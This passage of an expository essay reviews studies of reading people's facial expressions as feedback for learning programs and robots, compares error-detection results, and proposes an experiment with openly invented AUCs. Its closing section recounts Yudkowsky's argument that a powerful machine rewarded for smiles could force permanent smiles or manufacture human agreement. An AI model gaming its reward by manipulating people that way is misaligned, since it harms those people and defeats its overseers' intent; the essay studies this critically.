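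The second test used ten new people and a taxi that learned during the session. After each reaction, the program updated its probabilities and drove as if the most likely assignment were true. The taxi earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions. In seven of the ten, the most probable assignment at the end was one that led to the best driving. If only the two assignments that put passengers first led to the best driving, random guessing would pick one of them about a third of the time, and would do so in seven or more of ten sessions only about 2% of the time. In three sessions, the program's probability that passengers were worth the most rose to nearly 1.

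Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran these sessions at home with friends, who were unpaid and had no practice drive. They suspect that this made the results worse. The lack of pay plausibly did, but the friends may also have known what the project was about and made faces to help. If a researcher was in the room, the friends also had company, which tends to increase smiling.

For the third test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort rubbish. The robot earned $2 for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers used the taxi network to score how positive the faces looked during eight different arm movements, and averaged the scores across observers. The resulting ranking matched the true one with a tau of 0.70 (p = 0.034). This isn't comparable with the 0.209 the researchers themselves scored with the taxi, because they were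 judging one observer at a time, whereas the 0.70, like the advertising results, comes from averaging over many people's faces.

These results are encouraging, but the samples were very small. With only eight movements to rank, a few changes of position could change tau substantially. The live sessions tested new people on the old task, and the sorting test used a new task with people the network had already seen. None of the three tests combined new people with a new task, although a commercial robot would have to handle both at once.

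The problem was also easier with the taxi than it would be in a home. The program always had the timing of important events and had to consider only six possibilities. When the researchers trained networks to predict subtler things, such as whether the taxi had made the best available move, none did better than always predicting the average. They suspect this was partly because a person's face looks nearly the same from one moment to the next, while the labels differ.

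### Does this need a readout view?

Cui and colleagues cite Crivelli and Fridlund's argument that faces are tools for social influence, and conclude that the same expression may mean different things in different situations and on different people. Their method allows for this by labelling each face with what the taxi had just done. If observers tend to frown after a crash, the network can use the frown whether it expresses annoyance, appeals to an imagined companion or comes from working out the loss.

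For the same reason, the experiment can't show which view is right. The network would learn the same thing under either one. People who lose $5 are probably displeased, so a readout theorist would expect their faces to differ from those of people who have just gained $6. A social-tool theorist can point out that the observers knew about the camera and may have been reacting for whoever would watch the recording.

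The method needs correct labels, and the researchers tried to get them by tying observers' pay to the taxi's performance. The network learned to predict gains and losses of money, which match the observer's evaluation only if she cares about the money more than anything else in the game. Someone who enjoyed watching the taxi hit parked cars would have smiled at an outcome scored −5. Over three sessions with real money at stake, most people probably did want the taxi to do well. But the owner of a robot vacuum isn't paid according to how it performs, and she may laugh when it chases the cat without wanting it to do so again.

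The observers also had nothing to do except watch. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people in real life are usually busy with their own tasks, so a robot would first have to work out whether a frown was about the robot or an email. Knowing about the camera may also have made the observers' faces easier to read, as knowing about an observer did in the odour experiment. At home, people may show less once they stop noticing the robot's camera, or smile at everything when they have guests. A network trained on solitary observers would then make the same kind of mistake as the satisfaction software at the service counter.

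Another difficulty arises if the robot works well, because people who realise that it adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to manipulate it. The paper warns of this and gives the example of a hospital robot that has to share busy walkways. Like the customers who learned to wince at the lamp seller's prices, people could scowl at the robot just to make it back away, whatever they think of its navigation. A deliberate scowl may be clearer than an accidental one, so this isn't always bad. But a deliberate scowl is no longer implicit feedback, and a network trained on accidental scowls may respond wrongly to it.

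### Telling people that their faces count

A larger experiment shows how people's faces change when they believe a machine is using their expressions. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, and got usable data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*, pressing one key when it did well and another when it did badly. The program used a method called TAMER, which learns to predict which actions the trainer will approve of and then chooses those actions.

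The researchers told about half of the trainers that the program would also learn from their faces, and that they should look happy or sad to match each key press. In fact, only the key presses trained the program. Separately, some trainers saw a leaderboard comparing their program's score with those of relatives or friends training their own programs in the same room.

Li and colleagues then cut out two seconds of video around each of more than 200,000 key presses and trained a network to identify the key from the person's face. The key press served as the label, as the taxi's earnings did in EMPATHIC. They tested the network only on people it hadn't trained on, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

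| Condition | Trainers | Positive presses identified | Negative presses identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told to use faces too | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use faces | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Telling people to use their faces raised accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points, and they moved their mouths more. Li and colleagues think these participants were exaggerating. If so, accuracy rose because they were using their faces as deliberate signals. The 66% figure is a better guide to how accurate a machine could be with people who aren't trying to communicate with their faces, although even those trainers were busy judging the program and pressing keys.

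The leaderboard raised accuracy more, by 7 or 8 points, though it came with no instruction about faces. Perhaps competition made people care more about the result, as a readout theorist would say, or perhaps they were reacting for the family members they were competing against. The trainers sat facing away from each other, which makes the second explanation less likely but still possible, since people smile even for friends down the hall. The leaderboard groups were also larger, so the network may have had more examples to learn from.

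Some of the accuracy may have come from cues other than expressions. People who press one key for "good" and another for "bad" may glance towards the key they are about to press, and the network could have used those glances.

The researchers replayed the recorded games and replaced each key press with the network's prediction, so nobody trained Mario live with their face. In the first three conditions, the resulting programs played only a little better than programs trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for programs trained on whether each press was actually positive or negative. Both scores are low, since finishing the first level earns 100 points by itself.

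Performance in the replays rose at first and then fell, because trainers moved on to teaching tricks that earned no points, such as collecting mushrooms. Programs trained on the original key presses recovered, but those trained only on whether the feedback was positive or negative did not. The weight of the original feedback depended on the number of presses and how likely each was to refer to a given action. A face may therefore have to show how much someone approves, as well as whether they do. The taxi study gives little reason to expect faces to show this, since its observers' gestures were much the same for a $1 loss and a $5 loss.

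### A private code and a fixed table

Two earlier systems turned faces into rewards in other ways. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had a program choose a grip for each of a series of objects, a simplified version of a problem with prosthetic arms. When it chose badly, the user pressed a button that gave it a reward of −5. The program tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and learned which arrangements of those points usually preceded a button press. It could then respond to the face and avoid the penalty.

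In the hardest version, with a new object in every round, the user pressed the button about 137 times on average with this system and about 624 times with one that didn't use facial expressions. But the researchers tested only one well-trained user, and they asked that user to be as expressive as possible, with simple expressions that were easy to repeat. The comparison program also had little chance of doing well, because it learned about particular objects and no object appeared twice.

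The face-valuing program didn't learn which grip suits which object either. It learned to keep changing grips until the user gave what Veeriah and colleagues call a "go ahead" expression. This is very close to Fridlund's idea of a display as a move in an exchange, and it works because the expression has a settled effect for both the user and the program. The drawback is that the user has to approve every grip.

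Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used a fixed table of emotions. A network sorted the user's face into one of eight categories. "Happy" counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each counted as −1. With this feedback a small robot car learned to get through a maze. The program kept two sets of estimates, Q for rewards from the maze itself and H for human approval, and chose the action with the highest value of:

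α<sub>q</sub>Q + α<sub>h</sub>H

The two α's set the weight of each estimate. The program gradually reduced α<sub>h</sub> towards zero, so the person's reactions influenced the car most at the beginning, and feedback from the maze determined its behavior by the end. This makes the system robust to bad feedback from the person, but it also means that the car's success isn't strong evidence that the system interpreted the person's face correctly.

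Arakawa and colleagues report that the software got the sign of an expression wrong about 15% of the time. That rate includes only misread expressions, not cases where the software correctly detects a smile but the person disapproves. If smiles and frowns matched people's opinions 80% of the time, and the software read 85% of them correctly, the car would receive the correct sign only about 71% of the time.

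The study's main experiments couldn't show how common such mismatches are, because the feedback came from a simulated person who approved whenever the program moved closer to its goal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of the field, casts doubt on whether such feedback represents real people, who tend to give more praise than criticism and change their standards as the program improves.

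Newer evidence suggests that the negative half of the table is unreliable too. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software often classified people as "Sad" or "Disgust" while they concentrated on a robot's question or thought of an answer. Under the fixed table, the robot would receive −1 for asking something that made people think. EMPATHIC could in principle avoid this error, because a network trained on outcomes would give little weight to a lowered brow that appeared as often after gains as after losses.

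### After EMPATHIC

Much recent work on implicit feedback uses signals from outside the face. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a program converted people's brain responses into a steady stream of rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did significantly better than one that got only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with detailed rewards written by programmers.

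*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) uses near-infrared measurements of brain activity to try to estimate how well a program is performing. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to training robots. Brain responses may be harder to fake for an audience than a smile, but people have to wear a sensor, and researchers still have to establish that a response means disapproval rather than, say, surprise.

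*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye movements to infer which chatbot answers people prefer. According to the paper, future assistants are likely to use facial expressions as well. The data come from 59 online workers' 1,336 chatbot conversations, with the workers' stated preferences as labels. These labels avoid EMPATHIC's assumption that people want whatever they earn money for, but people have to give explicit feedback before the machine can learn from implicit feedback such as eye movements.

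Other researchers ask people for ratings instead of reading their reactions. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses data from people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The simulation paused at random so they could rate the robot's competence from 1 to 5, and a model learned to predict the ratings from how the robot and the people around it moved. The data also included ratings of how surprising the robot was, but the paper leaves them out because surprise can be good or bad depending on the context. A smile can also be a good or bad sign, and a machine can't tell which from the smile alone.

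Researchers still use faces in this work, some only to detect that a robot has made an error, which is easier than working out what the person wanted. Others have built programs in which smiles are themselves the goal. *Aura* (2026) uses a webcam to adjust a language model's explanations to the user's apparent state. In a user study, it shortened conversations compared with two ordinary language models and produced the largest learning gains. But *Aura* also warns that faces may not reliably reflect what people feel or think, and reports that users can find help offered in response to an expression "weird" because they never asked for it.

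## When robots make mistakes and users do or do not show it

A robot can learn about its mistakes from people's faces only if people notice the mistakes and their faces change when they do. Results from studies of failing robots seem to conflict on how often this happens, partly because the studies measure different things.

### A robot that explains recipes badly

Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had 40 people talk to Furhat, a robot with a human-like face projected onto its head. Each person had six conversations, 240 in all, in which the robot explained a recipe and asked questions. The researchers told participants that these were six different systems, but every conversation followed a script. The scripts contained four kinds of mistake: the robot interrupted, gave too much information, gave too little, or said something irrelevant.

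After replying to each of the robot's remarks, participants used a button to indicate whether the remark had been a mistake. Studies in this area rarely record people's own evaluations. Earlier ones mostly assumed that people noticed the mistakes the researchers had planned, or asked outsiders to label people's reactions. Janssens and colleagues divided the recordings into about 2,600 exchanges, each with a remark and the person's response. Participants had marked the remark as a mistake in 27.2% of them.

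The researchers then trained software to identify the marked exchanges from video of people's faces. They did not split any person's exchanges between training and testing, so the software was tested only on new people, like those a robot would meet in a shop.

They measured its performance by the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of mistakes a program detects against its rate of false alarms, as the threshold for calling something a mistake is lowered. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake than to a randomly chosen exchange without one. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

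Suppose a program gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three exchanges with mistakes, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two without. Matching each exchange that has a mistake against each one that doesn't makes six pairs. The exchange with the mistake scores higher in five of them, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Accuracy can be misleading when mistakes are uncommon. A program that never reported a mistake would classify 73% of these exchanges correctly, but its AUC would be only 0.5.

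The best of the programs had an AUC of 0.48. The test covered about a tenth of the exchanges, probably from only about four people. Even if we treat the exchanges as independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.56. So the software may have had a slight ability to detect mistakes, but not enough to be useful.

To check that their method could work, Janssens and colleagues applied it to 139 short clips from Tenor, a website of animated images, in which people looked either obviously confused or neutral. The AUC was 0.78, and the software classified 69.7% of the clips correctly. The AUC is better evidence that it could tell the two apart, because about 70% of the clips showed confusion, so labeling every clip as confused would have been about as accurate. But people share such clips because the expression is obvious, as the acted frustration was in the web-form research.

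### People couldn't tell either

The software may have missed something a person would have seen. It analyzed only the moments with the most facial movement, and in a trial the method for finding these moments picked out just 61% of those the researchers had marked by hand. So the researchers showed 20 whole exchanges, without sound, to 17 people who weren't familiar with the study.

These raters were right 56% of the time on average. Only 6 of the 20 exchanges contained a mistake, so answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, the same as the best rater. The raters reported a mistake in 50% of the exchanges that had one and in 41% of those that didn't.

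The raters didn't agree with each other either. Their agreement was −0.012, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what we'd expect by chance. Apparently they didn't share even a wrong idea of how people look when a robot makes a mistake, because that would have made them agree.

Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it in a way others can detect. This seems right for silent video of these conversations, though six mistakes are a small sample. A robot with a microphone could also pick up someone saying "What?"

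The researchers also ask whether the button affected people's facial expressions. If expressions are social tools, people may have frowned less at the robot because they were about to report its mistake with the button, which was a better way to communicate it. The readout view gives less reason to expect this, because a frown that expresses annoyance should appear with or without a button. Everyone in the study had the button, so we can't tell whether it made a difference.

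There are other possible explanations. The robot never responded to people's facial expressions, and after a conversation or two they may have stopped showing it any. They probably expected mistakes, and little depended on whether they understood the recipe.

### A coffee robot in a hallway

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, found that people reacted to almost every robot error. They left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter beside it. It had no face and didn't make conversation. Forty-nine people used it, in 26 solo visits and 13 visits by groups of two to seven.

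The researchers had programmed the robot to make occasional errors, such as forgetting the cup, and it also made unplanned ones. Once it dropped the coffee capsule on the floor, went through the motion of putting it in the machine, and brewed a cup of hot water. In total it made 43 errors, and users reacted in some way to 42 of them.

That doesn't contradict the recipe robot results. Stiber and colleagues counted any reaction, including talking, leaning in and walking away, and their coders could see what the robot had just done. Janssens and colleagues wanted to know whether people reacted differently to mistakes than to the robot's other behavior. Someone who smiles at everything a robot does will react to all its mistakes, but an observer couldn't use those smiles to tell when the robot had made one.

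Stiber and colleagues also report how often each kind of reaction occurred outside errors.

| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

Smiling looks equally common with and without errors, but the two columns use different units. The first counts errors, and people's initial reactions to them lasted about 9 seconds on average. The second counts whole interactions, which lasted more than five minutes on average and gave people many more chances to smile.

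If people smiled at random moments, just often enough for 62% of them to smile at least once in an interaction, the chance of a smile starting in any particular ten seconds would be roughly 3%. Smiling at 60% of errors would be about 20 times that, and a smile would be quite good evidence that something had gone wrong.

The real difference is probably much smaller. People tend to smile at particular moments, and many of their other smiles may have come at moments like the delivery of the coffee. The coders also allowed plenty of time for reactions to errors, which began after 19 seconds on average. A fair test would compare errors with similar actions that the robot carried out correctly, such as dropping a cup with picking one up.

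The different units make the evidence for grimaces stronger, because nobody grimaced outside an error even though the time outside errors was far longer. A grimace therefore seems to be a specific sign of an error, but it is unreliable because it was missing from 79% of errors. However, the coders may have been more likely to call a stretched mouth a grimace when they had just seen the robot drop something.

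Smiles were harder to interpret because people also smiled at companions, passers-by and their phones. Some people who had seen the robot fail on an earlier visit reacted when it got the same step right. One of them leaned in, smiled and gave it a thumbs up.

Few people answered the follow-up survey, so we can't tell what those who smiled at the robot's errors thought of the errors. The robot corrected its planned errors itself, so people who smiled at those may not have minded them much.

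### Reacting alone and in groups

When the coffee robot made an error in front of a group, every member reacted. Stiber and colleagues say this was not true of people on their own. This does not show a large audience effect, because the difference in whether anyone reacted comes from a single error. The percentages they report imply that 23 errors happened in front of groups and 20 in front of people alone. Only one error drew no reaction, and it must have happened in front of someone alone, so people alone reacted to 19 of their 20.

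Being in a group made much more difference to what people said. At 22 of the 23 errors in front of groups, somebody said something informative about the error, such as what had caused it. People who were alone did so at only 3 of 20 errors. Groups had more people who could comment, but most people alone in a hallway also have no reason to explain aloud that a capsule didn't drop.

Groups also produced 2.8 sentences a minute with extra information about the robot or the task, compared with 0.2 for people alone, and 4.2 sentences a minute unrelated to either, compared with 0.1. A robot would therefore get more information from a group's speech, but it would also have to filter out more irrelevant talk.

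Unfortunately, Stiber and colleagues don't report smiles and grimaces separately for groups and individuals. Groups might grimace more clearly at errors, or they might smile so much throughout that errors are harder to detect from their faces. People also chose whether to come alone or with others, and those who brought friends to see the coffee robot may have been hoping it would do something silly.

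### Learning one person's face

Two other 2025 studies report better results than the recipe study, but those results depend heavily on whose faces the researchers used in the test.

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) studied bystanders. Each participant sat alone and watched 30 short videos: ten of people failing at something, ten of robots failing, and ten in which nothing went wrong. A webcam filmed their faces from the front, and a device worn around the neck filmed them from below. The researchers had usable data from 25 people.

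When the researchers tested a program on people whose data it hadn't been trained on, it was right 60.6% of the time using facial measurements from the webcam and 65.8% of the time using the neck cameras. About 58% of the data came from the videos without failures, so labeling everything normal would have been nearly as accurate as using the webcam. When they instead trained a separate program on 5% of each person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy rose to 78.8% with the webcam and 84.7% with the neck cameras.

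Part of this improvement may come from learning how a particular person reacts, such as whether she raises her eyebrows or purses her lips when a robot falls. Or the program may have recognised a posture it had already seen in the same video, without learning anything about reactions to failure. The researchers chose the 5% at random from the whole session, so many test moments probably came just before or after a training moment, and faces change little from one second to the next.

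The same problem is worse in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, by Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025). They used recordings of 26 people whose conversations with a robot broke down several times in a row. They trained a separate program for each person, shuffled that person's data, and set aside a fifth of it for testing. Using facial measurements alone, the programs were 93.5% accurate at detecting whether an error had occurred. With body posture and sound added, they were 84.1% accurate at identifying whether a moment came before any error, or after the first, second or third.

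Liu and colleagues labelled everything before the first error "no error" and everything after it "error". A program could therefore do well just by telling the beginning of a recording from the end. If someone slumped in his chair after a minute, he would look different in the "error" part even if he hadn't noticed the error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the programs on new people.

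In another test, they trained the programs only on reactions to the first error, then tested them on reactions to later errors and on some error-free moments. Accuracy fell to 74%. They suggest that reactions change as errors pile up, with people confused at first and then more visibly frustrated.

Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, found a similar change in what people say they feel. They had 41 people ask for items from a robotic crash cart, a trolley of hospital emergency supplies. The researchers secretly controlled the robot and made it fail in its speech, timing, comprehension or search for the item. As failures repeated, people reported less confusion and more frustration. When they succeeded, they reported relief and confidence, but also surprise.

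A robot that learned to look for confused faces might therefore stop noticing its errors just as its user was losing patience. But participants reported their feelings after watching recordings of themselves, so they may have guessed some of those feelings from how they looked. The dataset includes both the reports and facial action units for 214 interactions, so other researchers can check how well the two match.

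### Teaching a robot the names of things

Crivelli and Fridlund describe a more successful study as an example of what artificial intelligence can gain from the social-tool view. In *Facial Communicative Signal Interpretation in Human-Robot Interaction by Discriminative Video Subsequence Selection*, Lang, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2012) had 11 people teach a robot the names of several objects, which the robot then named correctly or incorrectly. The participants thought the researchers were evaluating how well the robot could learn, but a person was controlling it, and the researchers wanted to see the participants' faces.

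Lang and colleagues cite Fridlund's argument that the meaning of a display depends on its context. They labelled each face by whether the robot had just given the right answer, rather than asking someone to label it as angry or puzzled. There were 221 successes and 227 failures. People who watched the videos correctly identified the robot's success or failure 82.0% of the time, and software was correct 79.5% of the time.

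The researchers tested the software on each video after training it on all the same teacher's other videos. This is a fairer test than splitting moments from one recording between training and testing, because each video shows a different answer from the robot. But it doesn't show how well the software would work on a new person. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 97% across teachers. Average accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers used the same settings for everyone, even though the software still trained on each teacher's own videos.

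| Study | Who was in the test? | Result | Result without looking at faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janssens and colleagues, recipes | New people | AUC of 0.48 | AUC of 0.50 |
| Parreira and colleagues, bystanders (webcam) | New people | 61% correct | About 58% |
| Parreira and colleagues, bystanders (webcam) | Same person as in training | 79% correct | About 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, successive errors | Same person as in training | 94% correct | Not reported |
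| Lang and colleagues, teaching | Same person as in training | 80% correct | About 51% |

The good results all come from programs trained on data from the same people they were tested on. A household robot could be trained on data from its owner, but a robot in a hospital corridor or a café often wouldn't have earlier data on the people around it.

This can't explain why human raters did so much better with the teachers (82%) than with the people discussing recipes (56%), so other differences between the two studies must have mattered.

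### Does it help to have someone to tell?

Perhaps people show a robot its mistakes when they have a reason to. Teachers want the robot to learn, so a frown or a shake of the head is useful. Someone who is listening to a recipe and has a button to press has less reason to frown. If so, a robot's presence isn't enough, since both groups were talking to one. People also have to think their reaction could influence what happens next.

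This would suit the social-tool view, but the mistakes also differed. The teacher knows immediately that a robot is wrong when it calls a banana a cup, but the listener may take several seconds to decide that slightly too much detail about a recipe is a mistake, and may hardly care. A readout theorist could say that the listeners showed less because they felt less. Janssens and colleagues describe a similar finding by Trung and colleagues, that software could detect a robot's technical failures from people's head and shoulder movements but did less well when the robot broke social norms.

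The teachers' speech may also have revealed whether the answer was right. Each video ran until the teacher had finished reacting. If teachers said "yes" after a right answer and "no, that's a banana" after a wrong one, the length of the reply and the mouth movements would be informative even without a facial display.

It is also unclear how far a robot counts as an audience. Crivelli and Fridlund say that we make faces at computers when they crash, and they ask whether these differ from the faces we make at people. They predict that displays will be most varied and last longest when another person is responding to them moment by moment. They expect displays to other animals to be briefer and less varied, and displays to objects to vary even less, except when the object is a computer that demands constant visual attention.

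Neither robot fits this scheme well. Furhat has a face and talks, but in the recipe study it did not respond to anyone's expression. The coffee robot was closer to an object, yet people made a wide range of displays in front of it. But they were in a public hallway, so the displays might have been meant for a friend, a passer-by or whoever would watch the recording. None of these studies compared how the same person reacted to a machine and to a human who made the same mistake.

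### Giving everyone the same error

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the mistake the same and change who can see the person's reaction. They could use the teaching task, because a wrong name is obvious and happens at a definite moment. Each participant would teach the robot four sets of objects, and the robot would misname the same number in each set.

For two of the sets, the robot would turn towards the participant's face and seem to follow it. For the other two, the experimenter would cover its cameras and explain that it was working from sound alone. In each condition, a friend would quietly watch one set, and the participant would be alone with the robot for the other. The robot would never respond to anyone's face. A hidden camera would film all four sets, and participants could have the recordings deleted when they learned about the camera. The order of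 the sets would vary from person to person so that growing frustration wouldn't always affect the same condition.

At the end, participants would watch a recording that showed only the robot and privately rate how bad each answer was and how annoyed or amused they had felt. Researchers could then compare mistakes that people rated the same way in different conditions. Half of the participants would also have a button for reporting mistakes during the task. If they showed less on their faces than the other half did, the button probably affected the recipe study too.

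FACS coders who didn't know the condition or the robot's answer would code each participant's face up to the moment the participant began to speak. Software trained on some participants' faces would then predict from other participants' faces whether the robot had answered correctly. The table gives invented AUCs for two simple theories, assuming the private ratings are the same in all four conditions.

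| Condition | If faces show feelings regardless of audience | If people direct their faces at whoever can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, robot can't see | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Alone, robot seems to see | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Friend present, robot can't see | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Friend present, robot seems to see | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most useful because they differ only in whether the robot seems able to see. If participants' faces revealed just as much when the robot's cameras were covered, that would count against the idea that people frown to tell the robot it is wrong. A defender of the social-tool view might say that participants were imagining someone else, so the researchers should ask after each set whether anyone had come to mind.

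A friend's presence might make people's faces more expressive but less informative, like the smiles at the service counter, so the researchers would have to report how much faces moved as well as how well they revealed the robot's mistakes. A readout theorist who expected people to follow a display rule and hide annoyance in front of friends would need to say so beforehand and predict lower AUCs in the last two rows.

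The result would also matter to robot designers. Janssens and colleagues suggest that robots should deliberately prompt people for feedback when they need it. If people reveal more to a robot that seems to see them, looking up at the user after an uncertain answer might be enough to get that feedback. If they don't, asking whether the answer was right would work better.

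## Training a machine to make people smile

Engineers can train a machine to use facial expressions as evidence about something else, or they can reward it for making people smile. In the taxi experiment by Cui and colleagues, the program used faces as evidence about which objects were worth money, then drove towards those objects. It got no reward for the smiles themselves. A machine that is rewarded for smiles can get its reward by doing anything that produces them. Similarly, a waiter can watch his customers' faces to find out whether the fish is good, but if the restaurant pays him for every smile, he can earn more by telling jokes or flattering people as well as by getting the kitchen to cook better fish.

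### Happy faces as a basic value

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, proposed using people's expressions of happiness to train machines. He wanted to protect people from machines far more intelligent than they are. He thought that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would always be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", so he suggested giving machines suitable values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful ones, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it.

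Hibbard's plan was more careful than simply counting smiles. His machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and they might value people's health and wealth. He warned against reducing their values to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

In 2003, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a machine could satisfy these values with a euphoria drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and a worthwhile job. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

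Yudkowsky (2008) repeated the objection in a book chapter, asking whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) had already seen a draft and, in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky accepts that the machine could tell human smiles from microscopic smileys, but argues that it might still count both as smiles. Suppose its training pictures include human smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. Those pictures don't determine which group a microscopic smiley belongs in. People know that it doesn't count as a smile because they know what they wanted the machine to do.

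Hibbard (2006) answered this well in *Re: Two draft papers*. He argued that people learn to classify things as others do, and that a machine could too if its reward for learning categories depended on agreeing with people. Almost everyone agrees that a microscopic smiley isn't a person.

But Yudkowsky has a second argument, which applies even if the machine classifies every face correctly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it will seem to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can force people's faces into permanent smiles. Greater intelligence wouldn't prevent this, because the machine wouldn't be making a mistake about what earns its reward.

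Hibbard's remark about his wife doesn't answer that argument, because he cares about her as well as about the sound of her voice. If a machine's reward depended only on faces, it could develop an excellent theory of human happiness and use it only to predict faces. To avoid this, its reward would have to depend on people's long-term happiness, with faces as one source of evidence. Hibbard moved some way towards this. By 2006 he had abandoned built-in recognition of emotions in favour of a design from 2004, in which the machine keeps relearning what happiness is and people's agreement reinforces what it learns. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine could manufacture that agreement.

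### A program that learned to draw smiling cats

Researchers have since built small systems that learn from smiles. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that had learned to draw from a large collection of human doodles. A web app showed people the network's sketches and filmed their faces through their webcams. Software estimated how much amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration each face showed, compared with that person's average.

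The researchers first checked how these expressions related to people's opinions. In a pilot study with 7 people and 30 sketches, ratings of quality correlated positively with contentment (.58) and amusement (.55), and negatively with concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41). These figures are imprecise because the pilot was small.

They then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches. Sketch RNN stores each drawing as a code of 128 numbers. One new network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the code, and a second learned to change the code so that the first would predict more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness.

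New viewers saw sketches from the original and retrained programs in random order, without knowing which was which. In a test with 76 people, faces showed significantly more amusement and less sadness at the retrained program's sketches, although neither result was far past the usual threshold for significance. In another test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the retrained program's 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

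The researchers think the machine learned that people smile more at cats with large, smiling faces. Viewers may like such cats, or may smile back at them as they would at a person. The preference test can't separate these explanations, because the researchers report one total for all kinds of drawing.

People also smiled for reasons unrelated to the quality of the sketches. Some smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own faces on the webcam feed, and one viewer smiled a lot at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder and less focused the more sketches they had seen.

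### Steering by other people's smiles

In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) used smiles to guide a simulated car. Five experienced drivers each explored a virtual maze for about 11 minutes while a webcam filmed them. The researchers then trained a network on about 64,000 frames to predict, from a given view of the maze, how likely a driver was to be smiling.

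The car already had a policy that imitated a human driver. At each step, it chose the steering angle *a* with the highest value of:

f(x, a) + γh(x, a)

Here *x* is what the car's camera shows, *f* is the imitation policy's score for the angle, and *h* is the predicted smile. The researchers set *γ*, which controls how much the smile counts, to 6. They also tried a version with predicted fight-or-flight responses instead of smiles. Each car drove for 2,000 seconds in total, restarting at a random place after every crash.

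| Policy | Average drive before a crash | Average area covered per drive | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted fight-or-flight | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 27 |

Compared with imitation alone, adding smiles made drives last 51% longer, increased the area covered by 46% and reduced crashes by 29%. These gains largely overlap, because a car that crashes less often drives for longer and covers more ground. Per second, the smile-guided car covered slightly less new ground than the imitation car (13.3 m² against 13.8 m²), so the smiles seem to have helped it avoid walls more than they helped it explore.

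The researchers also chose the γ that gave the best coverage in the same kind of test, so the gain may look larger than it would in a new maze. And they didn't try a network trained on shuffled smiles, which would have shown whether the drivers' expressions mattered or whether any extra preference for certain views would have helped.

The car used predictions based on five people who were no longer watching, so they couldn't smile or otherwise react to its driving, or try to influence it. Zadok and colleagues judged the car by how well it drove and how useful its pictures were for training vision software. If the network had learned something wrong about smiles, more crashes would probably have revealed it.

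### When the clumsier robot wins

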